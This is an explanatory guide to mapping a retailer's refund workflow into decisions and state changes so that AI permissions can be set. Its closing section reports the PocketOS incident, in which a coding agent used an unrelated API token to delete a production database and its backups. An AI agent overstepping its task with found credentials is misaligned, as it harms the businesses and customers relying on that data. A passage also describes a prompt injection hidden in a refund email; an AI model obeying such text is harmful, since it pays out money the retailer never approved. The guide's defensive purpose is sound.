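# Mapping a business workflow into decisions and state changes before deciding where AI may act

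## A workflow as a series of decisions and state changes

A workflow is a repeated series of steps that an organisation uses to turn a request or an event into an outcome. For example, an insurer turns a claim into a payment or a refusal. Most organisations now run their workflows with a mixture of staff, ordinary programs and, increasingly, AI models. Mapping a workflow means writing down each step before deciding who or what should carry it out.

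A step is the smallest part of a workflow that has one actor and either one decision or one state change. A decision is a choice among options, and it changes nothing until a person or system acts on it. A state change is a change to a record, an account, an access right, a physical object or what someone outside the business knows.

An insurance clerk makes a decision when she judges a claim valid. If she doesn't tell anyone or write it down, neither the claimant's money nor the insurer's is affected. Paying the claim is a state change because it moves money from one account to another. If she changes her mind after that, the insurer has to ask for the money back.

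A sales assistant with three customers called Martin has to choose which of them should get a confidential price list. A wrong choice does no damage until the assistant emails the list and the wrong Martin learns the prices. The customer database may be unchanged, so the definition of a state change has to include what outsiders know.

The line between a decision and a state change is harder to see when someone records the decision. Typing "valid" into a claim's status field is a state change because it alters a record, even though it feels like part of the decision. The change is often harmless, but if a program runs every night and pays every claim marked "valid", whoever marks a claim "valid" is in effect paying it.

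### Models, tools and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written out by a programmer. The models that offices mostly use take in text and produce text. On its own, such a model changes nothing outside its output, so it can write "I have refunded your order" when no money has moved.

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, which are functions that let it read from and change other systems. One tool might look up an order, and another might issue a payment.

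Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, describe agents as software that can sense, decide and act. Their proposed architecture has one layer that coordinates the work and does the reasoning, and a separate layer that triggers actions. Such actions include creating a case or changing its state, emailing an applicant, starting a software bot, and updating customer or accounting records. Nearly all of these are state changes in the sense above, and the bot is used to bring one about.

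Their fuller definition also requires the agent to act without human support or supervision. That requirement is awkward for mapping, since the map is supposed to help settle how much an agent may do unsupervised. An agent that can only look up orders is still an agent, though a very limited one.

### The refund example

Imagine an online retailer that receives 400 refund requests a day by email. The average refund is $60, and the largest order is $1,200. Granting every request would return about $24,000 a day to customers. Staff take two days to notice a systematic error, meaning a mistake that recurs in case after case. All of these figures are invented.

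Handling a refund involves a series of small steps between the incoming email and the closed request, including finding the order, checking it against the refund policy, paying the customer, and writing back to them.

Suppose a manager at this retailer wants to know whether AI can do customer service. There is no useful yes-or-no answer, because a model might sort incoming emails very well and still promise refunds that the policy excludes. Even a carefully measured error rate for the whole job would not help much, because it would count a mislabeled email and a wrong payment of $1,200 as one mistake each.

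The question "May this model write this field?" specifies an actor, an operation and a target. Staff can test it by running the model on last month's requests and comparing what it would have written with what the field should contain. An administrator can then enforce the answer by granting or withholding one permission. The answer can differ by field, so the model might be allowed to write "reason for return" but not "refund amount".

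Evidence can show how well a model performs a task, but a person with authority has to give it permission to act. AI Engineer's *Workflow Automation*, an overview for software builders, states that "Interpretation does not confer authority". For example, a model can propose a category for a request without gaining the right to act on it. The overview also distinguishes drafting a support reply, which produces text, from resolving the request, which means the customer has received the agreed service. A retailer that counts drafts as resolutions will greatly overestimate how much it has automated.

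### Writing decisions down

People broke processes down this way long before AI models existed. In the late 1950s, General Electric tried to automate the flow of information through its factories, from customer order to finished product, and its staff were startled by how many choices this involved. Kavanagh (1960), in *TABSOL*, estimated that a typical manufacturing business makes tens of thousands of elementary decisions per working day, such as what size of fuse to use in an order or what delivery date to promise. He defined a decision, in its simplest form, as selecting one alternative from an allowed set of possible actions.

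Kavanagh also separated operating decisions from planning decisions. An engineer makes a planning decision when choosing fuses for the cheap product line and circuit breakers for the expensive one, and an operating decision when picking the fuse for a particular order, given the voltage and current. At the retailer, writing the refund policy is planning, and applying it to Tuesday's email about a cracked kettle is operating. A workflow map mostly covers operating decisions. Kavanagh could assume that the same conditions would always lead to the same operating decision. That assumption needs checking with an AI model, because the model can interpret the same email differently on a second run.

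The tool that came out of the General Electric project was the decision table, which lists conditions and the outcomes that follow from them. Grad (2016), in *Decision Tables Make for Better Decisions*, recalls thinking of the layout at three in the morning in a motel in Fort Wayne, Indiana. His illustration, slightly reworded here, settles whether to accept an order on credit:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
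|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit sufficient? | yes | no | no | no |
| Good payment history? | – | yes | no | no |
| Special clearance? | – | – | yes | no |
| Approve the order | X | X | X | |
| Return the order to Sales | | | | X |

Each column is one complete rule, and a dash means that the condition doesn't affect that rule. The format is useful because it makes gaps and contradictions visible. If no column covers a combination of conditions, nobody has considered that case.

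Grad and Kavanagh worked on the same project but disagreed about how people made the decisions they were recording. Kavanagh thought people decided quite rationally but left the logic unwritten. Grad, who interviewed the engineers designing small motors, remembers finding no particular reason for a shaft's length, and that even a single engineer chose bolts inconsistently. Both can be right about different decisions. But an organisation about to hand decisions to a model should probably expect that some, like those Grad described, have no settled rule for the model to follow.

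These early tables also blur the distinction between a decision and a state change. Grad describes the entries in the lower half as possible decisions or "Actions", as though the two were the same. In Kavanagh's sample table, about getting from New York to Boston, one row has the outcome "train" and an instruction to cancel the plane. Reaching that row is a decision, but the airline still holds the seat until someone contacts it to cancel.

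Grad concedes that decision tables never became a standard way to design programs; programmers preferred flow charts. The idea returned in the Decision Model and Notation (DMN) standard. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes standards for the computer industry, adopted version 1.0 in September 2015, according to the version history of OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024). DMN combines diagrams, which show what each decision depends on, with an expression language precise enough for a computer to execute. *Intelligent BPM Systems*, by FICO, a contributor to the standard, describes a decision as determining an output value from input values using some logic.

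OMG designed DMN to work alongside Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), which shows activities and the order in which they happen. A business can draw the route of a refund request in BPMN and put the rules for granting it in DMN. According to Wikipedia's article *Decision Model and Notation*, decision logic under the standard is expected to run as a service that is stateless and free of side effects. The service takes in the facts of a case and returns a decision, remembers nothing afterwards and changes nothing elsewhere. Any state change, such as a payment or an email, happens in the process that called the service.

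### Separating the plan from its execution

Workflow software also separated describing a process from running it. In the early 1990s, vendors were selling many workflow products that could not work together, so a group of companies formed the Workflow Management Coalition to agree on standards. Its founding document, *The Workflow Reference Model* (Hollingsworth, 1995), is usually dated to 1994, though the issue in circulation is dated 19 January 1995.

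Hollingsworth splits the work into build time and run time. At build time, people translate a real procedure into a process definition, which contains the activities, the rules for moving between them, and the people or programs involved. At run time, software called a workflow engine reads the definition, creates a separate instance for each case, and passes activities to staff or applications. This separation lets a business change its procedure without rebuilding all the software underneath, and inspect and debate the procedure before any case goes through.

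Hollingsworth describes the running system as a "state transition machine". Each case moves between states such as "running", "suspended" and "completed" when an event occurs or the engine takes a control decision. A map for AI needs a broader sense of "state", because these states cover only the progress of the case. Application data, such as the amount a customer has actually received, sits in other programs, where the engine cannot access it. A refund case could therefore reach "completed" even though the payment failed. AI Engineer therefore distinguishes a model's proposal, the workflow's progress and the accepted facts in the business record, and warns that all three can be saved and still disagree.

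Hollingsworth, who wrote the reference model, later accepted in *The Workflow Reference Model 10 Years On* that it was also weak on information. It could have specified what information goes into and comes out of every activity. The omission was perhaps tolerable when clerks ran the process, but it is much less tolerable with an AI model, because somebody has to explicitly grant the model access to data.

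### Four stages of automation

The notations and the workflow engine do not determine how to divide the work between people and machines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, had often ranked automation on a single ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead distinguished four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

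In the refund process, a program might fetch the customer's email and the matching order. A model might then work out that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. A member of staff chooses between a refund and a replacement, and the payment system returns the $60. A different actor performs each of the four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so "the refund process is automated" would be a poor description. Only the last function moves the customer's money.

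Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design mainly by its effect on the people who remain: their workload, their awareness of the situation, whether they grow complacent and whether their skills fade. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. The researchers started from the premise that automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it. When a model summarizes refund emails, for example, the employee's job changes from reading every email to reading the summaries.

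Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions don't match real-life observations. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting an operator's performance from the design alone, but less of one for anyone using the four functions as a checklist of who does what.

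As a checklist, though, the four functions are too coarse to settle permissions. "Carrying out" covers adding a note to an order and paying out $1,200, and a retailer may well want a model to do one and not the other. So the map goes down to single steps, and for each step it records six things:

- Actor: the person, program or model that carries out the step, together with the authority it uses.
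- Data: what the step reads and what it writes.
- System of record: the system whose entry counts as the truth when copies disagree.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the effects, who that is, and at what cost.
- Maximum plausible harm: the worst outcome the step could cause under failures one can reasonably expect, including repeated and unnoticed ones.
- Reviewer evidence: what a person needs to see in order to judge the step without relying on the model's own word.

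## How to map a process step by step

Before anyone can fill in those six fields, someone has to divide the process into steps. That work begins with identifying one trigger, the event that starts the process, and one end state, the condition that finishes it. The retailer's trigger is an email in which a customer asks for a refund. Its end state is a closed ticket (the record that support software keeps for each request), with the customer either refunded or refused, and told the outcome.

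Refunds can also start with a phone call or with a bank reversing a card payment, and these need separate maps because their first steps differ. The end state should be something an outsider could verify from the records, such as "payment confirmed, reply sent, ticket closed" rather than "customer satisfied".

### Listing and labelling the steps

The person drawing the map can list the steps from the written procedure, then correct the list against past cases. For example, they might follow thirty closed refund requests through the ticket system, the order database and the payment records, and ask staff about anything the records don't explain. If the procedure requires a photo of every damaged item but staff skip the photo for anything under $20, the map should include that exception, because a model that had only the written procedure would ask for those photos too.

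*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) recommends a similar order: understand the manual workflow first, then divide it into reasoning steps, decision points and actions. Its example divides the planning work of small tourism firms into a chain of jobs, such as taking in emails, filtering bookings, looking up available activities, coordinating transport and producing a planning sheet. All of these jobs then go to AI agents, but a map meant to settle where AI may act has to leave open, at this stage, who or what does each job.

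Each step should have a verb and an object, as in "read the order" or "pay the customer", because an administrator needs both to grant a permission. Labels such as "refund handling" and "verification" have neither. The object should also be narrow, because "update the customer record" could mean correcting a misspelled name or redirecting a parcel to a new address.

The mapper then labels each step as a decision or a state change. One test is to imagine the process stopping just after the step. If something would already be different, including what an outsider knows, the step is a state change. Otherwise it is probably a decision, and the mapper should be able to name the options.

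Some decisions on the map have no fixed list of options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which concerns models built for fast decisions, separates choosing an option from extracting a value. Finding the purchase date in a customer's email is extraction, because the answer could be any date. Judging whether that date falls within the return period is a choice between yes and no. Both count as decisions because neither changes anything by itself, but it helps to note on the map which is which. A retailer can test a yes-or-no choice by counting wrong answers, but for an extracted amount, the size of each error also matters.

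### When to split a step and when to stop

A step needs splitting if it contains both a decision and a state change, involves two actors, or touches two systems. One actor may deserve a permission that the other doesn't, and a change can succeed in one system and fail in the other.

The hardest cases are verbs that hide a choice, such as "process", "handle", "review" and "resolve". One way to find the choice is to ask whether two competent employees could do the step differently. If they could, the step contains a decision that someone has to write down.

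"Process the refund" is one line in the retailer's written procedure, but it covers four steps: decide eligibility, set the amount, approve, and pay. On the screen, the clerk only types a figure and clicks a button. For the customer with the $60 kettle, she first checks that the purchase is recent enough and that a crack counts as damage. She then decides whether to return the $60 alone or the delivery charge as well. If the sum is large, she asks a supervisor. Then she clicks, and the money leaves the account. A model could be excellent at judging eligibility and still add delivery charges that the policy excludes, and nobody could express that difference if the four steps stayed as one line.

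A verb such as "reject" can cover several operations. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) give the example of rejecting a late student assignment, which means retrieving the student's name and ID, recording the details in a database, and emailing the student. They point out that an organisation could replace this sequence with a single rule that a rejected assignment must not be deleted without informing the student. The agent could then send the email before or after updating the database. A mapper should therefore ask whether staff follow an order because it matters or out of habit. In the retailer's process, the order matters at one point at least, because a reply sent before the payment could tell a customer about a refund that then failed.

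A step has been split far enough when splitting it further would not change any permission. For example, paying a customer involves connecting to the payment provider, proving the retailer's identity, transmitting the amount and receiving a confirmation. Nobody would let an actor do the first two and forbid the third, so "pay" stays a single step. This rule requires the mapper to guess at permissions before anyone has set them. When in doubt, it is better to split, because two lines with the same permissions are easy to merge later, while a difference within one line may go unnoticed.

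By the same rule, recording a decision usually doesn't need its own line, because anyone allowed to choose a ticket's category must also be able to enter it. It does need one when another program acts on the entry, as with the insurer's "valid" status.

### Finding hidden state changes

Office software does many things that nobody on the staff explicitly asked for. The retailer's ticket system emails an acknowledgement whenever it creates a ticket. Entering "damaged" as the reason for a return triggers a rule that opens a compensation claim against the courier. Setting a ticket's status to "awaiting customer" starts a seven-day deadline, after which the software closes the request. Even reading a record can have an effect. When a clerk opens an order, the page requests the parcel's location from the courier's website, so the courier learns that somebody is looking into that delivery. If the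 page sent a query to a fraud-checking firm instead, that firm might learn the customer's name and email address.

These effects are easy to miss because the software reports only that the requested action succeeded. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform for managing company records and requests, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. One workflow lowers the employee's security clearance when they hold more than three items, and a second then removes any equipment that exceeds the new clearance. The agent receives only a success message for each assignment.

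Gupta and colleagues then let agents see a log of every database change alongside the usual success messages. Task completion rose as much as sevenfold, though the typical gain was smaller. They warn that such logs are often slow, expensive and restricted to people with special access. A mapper has an easier job than a working agent, because she can perform each step once in a test copy of the system and compare the records before and after.

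The other method is to read the system's configuration and list every rule that mentions the field in question. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps an AI model predict which fields will change after an action. The benchmark score is the number of changes that appear in both the prediction and the real log, divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-5 scored 9.8% without the business rules and 41.8% with them. The score with the rules rises to 61.5% if a prediction only has to name the right table and field, which is closer to what a mapper needs.

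Reading the rules is very useful, but relying on a model's reading alone would be a mistake. Newer models may do better than the ones in this test, but Nair and colleagues explain that some outcomes depend on the order in which the software runs its rules, which the configuration doesn't fully reveal. Running the step in a test copy catches these cases.

Neither method is complete. A platform's log covers its own tables, so it may not contain the query that went to the courier. The mapper should also ask the technical staff for a list of every outside service that the system contacts. The findings go out of date as administrators change the rules. A map should have a date, and when a rule changes, someone should recheck the steps that use the affected field.

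### The ten refund steps

Applying the procedure to the retailer produces ten steps. The last column contains invented examples of what a mapper might find in the test copy.

| | Step | Label | What it settles or changes | Hidden effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store the message | State change | Creates a ticket containing the email | Customer gets an acknowledgement |
| 2 | Classify it | Decision | Whether this is a refund request, and the reason | "Damaged" opens a courier claim |
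| 3 | Read the order | Decision | Which order the email is about | Page queries the courier |
| 4 | Decide eligibility | Decision | Whether the policy allows a refund | None found |
| 5 | Set the amount | Decision | How much to return | None found |
| 6 | Draft the reply | Decision | What the reply would say | None found |
| 7 | Approve | Decision | Whether the payment and reply may go ahead | Approval releases the payment |
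| 8 | Pay | State change | Moves money to the customer | Payment provider emails a receipt |
| 9 | Send the reply | State change | What the customer knows | None found |
| 10 | Close the ticket | State change | Ends the case | Customer gets a survey |

Two of the labels are debatable. "Read the order" fits the definition of a step poorly, because a pure lookup involves no choice and changes nothing. It counts as a decision here because many customers don't give an order number, so someone has to choose among their recent purchases. It also needs its own line because access to customer data requires separate permission. Drafting is a decision in the loose sense of choosing a wording, and the saved text has no effect while it stays in the drafts folder.

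A single approval covers both the payment and the reply because the same supervisor reviews them on one screen. If the retailer wanted the finance team to approve payments and the support team to approve wording, the stopping rule would require eleven steps.

Only four of the ten steps are meant to change anything. The hidden effects add five more changes: the acknowledgement, the courier claim, the courier query, the receipt and the survey. The courier claim is the most troublesome. A manager who thinks a category is only a label might let a model classify emails without realising that this also lets it start disputes with a supplier. The retailer can either give the claim its own step or change the rule. If it changes the rule so that a claim opens only when a member of staff asks for one, and maps courier claims separately, classification becomes only a decision.

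The table describes a request that goes smoothly, so the mapper's next step is to add the exceptions. *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* (2026), which covers using language models to turn written descriptions into process diagrams, has a useful checklist for this. The items for each decision point are the required inputs, the possible outcomes and the condition for each outcome, including a default path for cases that meet none of the conditions.

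At step 3, for instance, the required input is something that identifies the order. If it is missing, staff ask the customer for it and set the ticket to "awaiting customer", which starts the seven-day deadline. If the answer at step 4 is no, the case skips steps 5 and 8, but the refusal still needs a draft and an approval. If the supervisor refuses at step 7, the case goes back to the step she objects to. Every decision should default to a member of staff, never to the payment step.

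State changes also need failure paths. The worst failure here is a payment request that gets no response, because the money may or may not have moved. Trying again could pay the customer twice, so the failure path should be to check the payment record rather than retry. Another exception starts before step 1, when a customer emails twice and creates two tickets for one kettle. Each ticket looks normal on its own, so step 3 has to include a check for an earlier refund on the same order.

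### Attempts to do this formally or by machine

In *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, Fournier and Limonad (2026) propose the Task-Decision-Flow model, which divides a process between AI agents and conventional software, and CUGA FLO, a program that implements it. A conventional workflow engine controls the sequence of steps and calls on an AI agent at chosen points. Task agents do the work of a step, decision agents choose the route where the process forks, and a flow agent can recommend a change to the sequence, such as skipping ahead or stopping.

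Their demonstration is a loan application. A task agent produces a credit score between 0 and 1 under a written policy that includes the words "Do not approve or reject". A separate decision agent sends applications towards approval if they score above 0.6, or above 0.75 for loans over 50,000. The separation is sensible, but a task agent that gives 0.61 where 0.59 would be right has in effect approved the loan, even though its policy forbids this. The payout step also combines a check, a payment and a change to a record, which the tests above would split. Fournier and Limonad separate doing work from choosing a route, which is different from separating decisions from changes.

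The CUGA FLO paper tests the system on this one small example and describes two runs. An applicant with a score of 0.6625 gets the loan, while an applicant with 0.82 doesn't, because a regulatory restriction applies to that person's ID. The paper reports no error rates and acknowledges that the program can't guarantee that an agent follows its policy.

*Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the decision points in 1,072 public "skills", which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The model read each skill three times and supported each decision point with an exact quotation, which a program then checked against the text. The researchers sorted the resulting 17,865 points into three groups: 21.3% could be settled by ordinary code, 64.5% were choices from a limited list, and 14.2% needed open-ended writing.

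In the refund process, adding up the prices of returned items is work for ordinary code, picking the reason for a return is a choice from a list, and drafting the reply is open-ended writing. Sorting steps this way helps reduce costs, since a cheap program or a small model can do much of the work. It doesn't help with setting permissions, because a step that needs little intelligence can still move money. In the researchers' shopping example, clicking "buy now" is in the group for ordinary code because there is nothing left to decide by that point. Paying a refund would be in the same group.

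Li and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent follows a procedure as typed steps instead of reading it as prose. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 55.2% to 83.2% on 268 simulated customer-service tasks and from 82.8% to 96.3% on simulated household tasks. Exact matches in a simulated web shop rose from 34.4% to 38.0%. These results are encouraging for teams planning to map a process. But the typed version also moved routine operations into code and kept the model's input shorter, so the improvement isn't due to labeling the steps by type alone. The customer-service procedures were also already in machine-readable form, which most companies' procedures are not.

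A further experiment suggests that choices from a list should not all be treated alike. The researchers trained a small, fast model to make these choices and normally had it pass uncertain ones to the large model. When they removed that safeguard, customer-service success held at 84.3%, but success on the household tasks fell sharply to 40.3% because early mistakes derailed long searches.

The extraction itself has had less testing. The researchers report that two passes of a language model agreed 89.2% of the time when choosing the right option at a decision point, but this doesn't show that the list of decision points was complete. Matching a quotation to the instructions confirms only that the quoted words appear there, so it can't detect a decision that nobody wrote down.

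The more theoretical work is useful mainly for its examples. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) analyses a travel-expense process in which a named person decides at every fork. The traveller marks a trip as "customer-facing" or "internal", and the label determines who reviews the claim. The process cannot verify the label, so a traveller with poor receipts may choose the one that leads to the more lenient reviewer. The refund process has the same weakness if customers pick the reason for a return, since "arrived damaged" may qualify for free postage and "changed my mind" may not. The mapper should list the choice of reason as a decision and the customer as its actor.

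De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the time needed to check automatically whether everyone's goals can be guaranteed in such a process grows doubly exponentially with the size of its description. A function like 2^(2^n), for example, is 256 when n is 3 and over four billion when n is 5. Real processes may be far from the worst case. The paper's results are mathematical and include no trial in a working business.

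Calvanese and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than an experiment, and they list the lack of evaluation frameworks among the field's open problems. So the case for mapping rests on simulated tasks and worked examples. A fixed list of steps also doesn't suit systems in which agents select their own tasks, the most advanced pattern that Dumas and colleagues describe.

### Work as imagined and work as done

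People who study workplaces often object, with good reason, that process maps describe work as managers imagine it. Fournier and Limonad discuss workarounds, in which staff deliberately depart from the official process to get the job done. They also note that a few standard routes commonly account for most cases, while a long tail of unusual ones is handled outside the automated process. Calvanese and colleagues add that important business logic is often scattered across diagrams, scripts, rules and the unwritten habits of staff. A map based on interviews with managers would miss much of this.

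Process mining uses software to reconstruct the routes that cases actually took. It needs records that give each event's name, time and case number. The retailer handles about 12,000 refund requests in a 30-day month, and process mining could count how many went from classification to payment without approval. If 900 did, the approval step shown on the map does not always happen.

However, process mining can only use what some system recorded. If a clerk asks a colleague a question in person, no event is logged. The records also capture state changes much better than decisions. They may show that someone entered $60 at 10:14, but not why she chose $60. This gap is serious because the retailer is considering handing the decisions to a model.

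Reading individual cases and talking to the staff who handled them can supply the reasons, but samples miss rare routes. If one request in a hundred takes an unusual route, a random sample of thirty has about a 74% chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 30). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such request, the mapper needs about 300 cases, which is most of a day's requests at this retailer. If only one request in a thousand takes the route, she needs about 3,000.

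The two methods work better together. Process mining finds the unusual routes among all 12,000 requests, and the mapper then reads a few cases from each route, along with the most expensive refunds. But past cases only show how staff handled the requests they received. Once a model is answering the emails, it may make mistakes that no clerk made, and customers may learn to word their requests differently, so the retailer should keep sampling cases after deploying the model.

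## Who acts, what data is touched, and which system holds the official record

Now that the ten refund steps are listed, the mapper can start on the six fields. The actor, the data and the system of record come first because most of the answers can already be found in account settings, in database documentation or by asking the technical staff. Harm and reversibility are much harder to judge without those answers.

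### Who acts

The actor field needs three entries: who performs the step, whose credentials the performer uses, and who answers for the result. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or an API token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password). The person who answers for the result has to explain it if it is wrong, and needs the power to stop the step.

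When a clerk logs in to the payment page and refunds $60, all three entries contain her name. If she lets an agent work in her browser while she is logged in, the agent clicks the button, but the payment log still shows a refund by the clerk. If the agent refunds $600 instead of $60 while she is at lunch, she could fairly argue that she did nothing, and the manager who allowed the software could argue that the login was hers.

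Letting an agent use a clerk's login causes problems even when nobody disputes who is to blame for a mistake. The agent gets all the clerk's permissions, perhaps including access to gift cards and home addresses, which it doesn't need for refunds. If she is promoted, the agent's permissions grow with hers. The retailer can't lock out the agent without locking her out too. If the retailer requires two people to approve large refunds, the software probably checks only for two different logins, so an agent using both employees' logins could satisfy the rule alone.

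The usual remedy is to give the agent its own account and record separately which person it is acting for. The agent should then be able to do only what both its own permissions and that person's allow. If the agent can look up any order but the clerk handles only kitchen goods, the agent should find only kitchen orders when it works for her. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a similar rule that users can't give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

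Standards for this are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project on how access systems can tell agents from people, link an agent to a specific user, and link each action to the agent that took it. Much of the draft consists of questions, including how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. Until NIST publishes its practice guide, companies have to design their own arrangements, but they can build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password.

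The entry for who is accountable should name an employee and a deputy. If it lists only "the AI team," staff won't know whom to call when refunds go wrong on a Saturday night.

### What each step reads and writes

The data field lists the fields a step reads and, separately, the fields it writes. A single record can contain fields with very different risks, so "access to orders" is too vague. The retailer's order record contains the item, price and purchase date, along with the customer's home address and the last four digits of a card. Classifying an email requires none of these, and finding the right order requires only the item, price and date.

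For both lists, the mapper should record what the step needs and what its credentials allow, because credentials can allow much more than the step needs. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with the connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write all of it. The vendor's credentials can't be limited to certain tables or made read-only. If the retailer kept its orders there and gave the agent that string, the map might say "read the price" while the agent could delete every order. The retailer could prevent this with a small program that holds the credential and offers the agent only a price lookup.

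Opening an order page already sends a query to the courier, and giving the data to a model can disclose much more. Many companies use models that run on another firm's servers, so every field the model reads goes to that firm. Anything in the model's input can also turn up in its output. Suppose a couple share an account with the retailer and one of them writes in about the kettle. The model's reply could mention the birthday present the other one bought last week, but only if it had been given their order history.

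Booth and colleagues raise the harder problem of judging how sensitive data becomes when an agent combines it from several places. A home address and a request to hold parcels until the 20th are each fairly ordinary, but a burglar who had both would know which house is empty.

Files that contain passwords or tokens need particular care because an agent that reads one may gain new authority. The list of what the agent can read should include every such file it has access to, even those the step doesn't need.

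### Tracing untrusted text

The other danger in reading is text that outsiders wrote. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that material. For example, a customer could add a line in white text to a refund email saying that the retailer has already agreed to pay $1,200. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but a model might act on it.

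The mapper can work out in advance how far such text could travel. IMDA recommends a method called taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. A simple version for a workflow map has four stages:

1. Mark every field that an outsider can write. At the retailer, these include the subject, text and attachments of the email, the delivery note on the order, and the wording of the courier's tracking page.
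2. Find each step that reads a marked field, and mark everything that step writes.
3. Repeat until no new fields gain a mark.
4. List the state changes that use a marked field.

If a model performs a step, the mapper should assume that anything in the model's input, including text the model read earlier in the same session, can affect anything in its output.

In the refund process, the customer's email affects the reason for the return, the choice of order, the judgement of eligibility, the amount and the draft reply. The payment step uses the amount and the sending step uses the draft, so the email can influence both steps.

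A map with marks almost everywhere isn't much help, so the mapper should also note how much an outsider could express through each field. If the reason for a return has only five permitted values, a hostile email could lead the model to pick "damaged" over "changed my mind", but it couldn't insert a sentence. The draft reply is free text, so it could contain anything, including a link to a fake payment page. The refund amount is a number, so its danger depends on the limits. If an ordinary program rejects any refund above what the customer paid, an email about a $60 kettle can't produce a $1,200 refund.

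The trace also has to extend beyond a single case. A customer might type a delivery note when ordering in March, and the model might read it in May while handling a refund. By then the note is in the retailer's own database and looks like internal data. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, so that systems can consider their origin when an agent tries to act. The retailer could start by labelling such fields "written by customer".

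### Which entry counts

The system of record is the one whose entry counts when copies disagree, and it can differ from field to field. At the retailer, the order database is the system of record for what a customer bought and at what price, the payment provider for the amount refunded, and the ticket system for who approved the refund.

Other systems contain copies. For example, the ticket shows the price so that staff don't have to open the order. A cache is a temporary copy that software keeps to save time, such as the parcel's location an hour ago. A test environment, often called staging, is a copy of the software, and often of the data, where staff can try changes without affecting customers.

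Suppose an agent changes the kettle's price on the ticket from $60 to $600. The next update from the order database restores the $60 price. If the agent makes the same change in the order database, the update copies $600 to the ticket, the finance report and the customer's account page. All of them now agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up a stock figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little stock.

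An error in a copy can still do damage if someone acts on it before the next update. Say the order database has an "already refunded" field that is copied from the payment provider every night. A customer emails at 9 a.m. to request a refund for her kettle, then emails again at 3 p.m. Staff refund the first request at noon, but the field still shows no refund at 3 p.m., so the second request looks valid too. The payment step should therefore check the payment provider's record immediately before issuing a refund.

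Test environments need similar checking, because an environment labelled "test" may still be connected to live systems. The mapper should find out whether it shares any storage, credentials or outside services with the live environment. For example, a test copy that uses the live email account can still email real customers.

### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. The fullest account of the incident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. He writes that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*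 entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request, which deleted the volume containing the live production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored on that volume.

The next morning, he writes, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients rebuild recent bookings from emails, calendars and the payment histories at Stripe, a payments company. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database but still existed in Stripe, which kept billing them. For a time, PocketOS's official record of its clients was therefore less accurate than Stripe's.

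Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, confirms the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token had the widest access Railway offers, and the deletion took effect immediately, although the same action on Railway's website had a 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway may have learned this from Crane.

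Crane is the main source for the staging task, the token's original purpose, the nine-second figure and the disruption to rental businesses. Many news articles repeat his post, so they add little independent evidence. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

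Why the agent requested the deletion is the least certain part. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* cautions that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable because it depends heavily on this self-diagnosis. That seems right, because a model can write a convincing explanation of a mistake without having any record of what caused it. But the map doesn't depend on the agent's reason, because the request succeeded only because the token allowed it. Crane writes that the agent had explicit safety rules, but those didn't limit what the token could do.

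Reports of the recovery differ partly because they describe different points in time. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports a partial backup with significant gaps, which matches Crane's first post. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. Both companies confirm a recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway, and no independent check seems to have been published.

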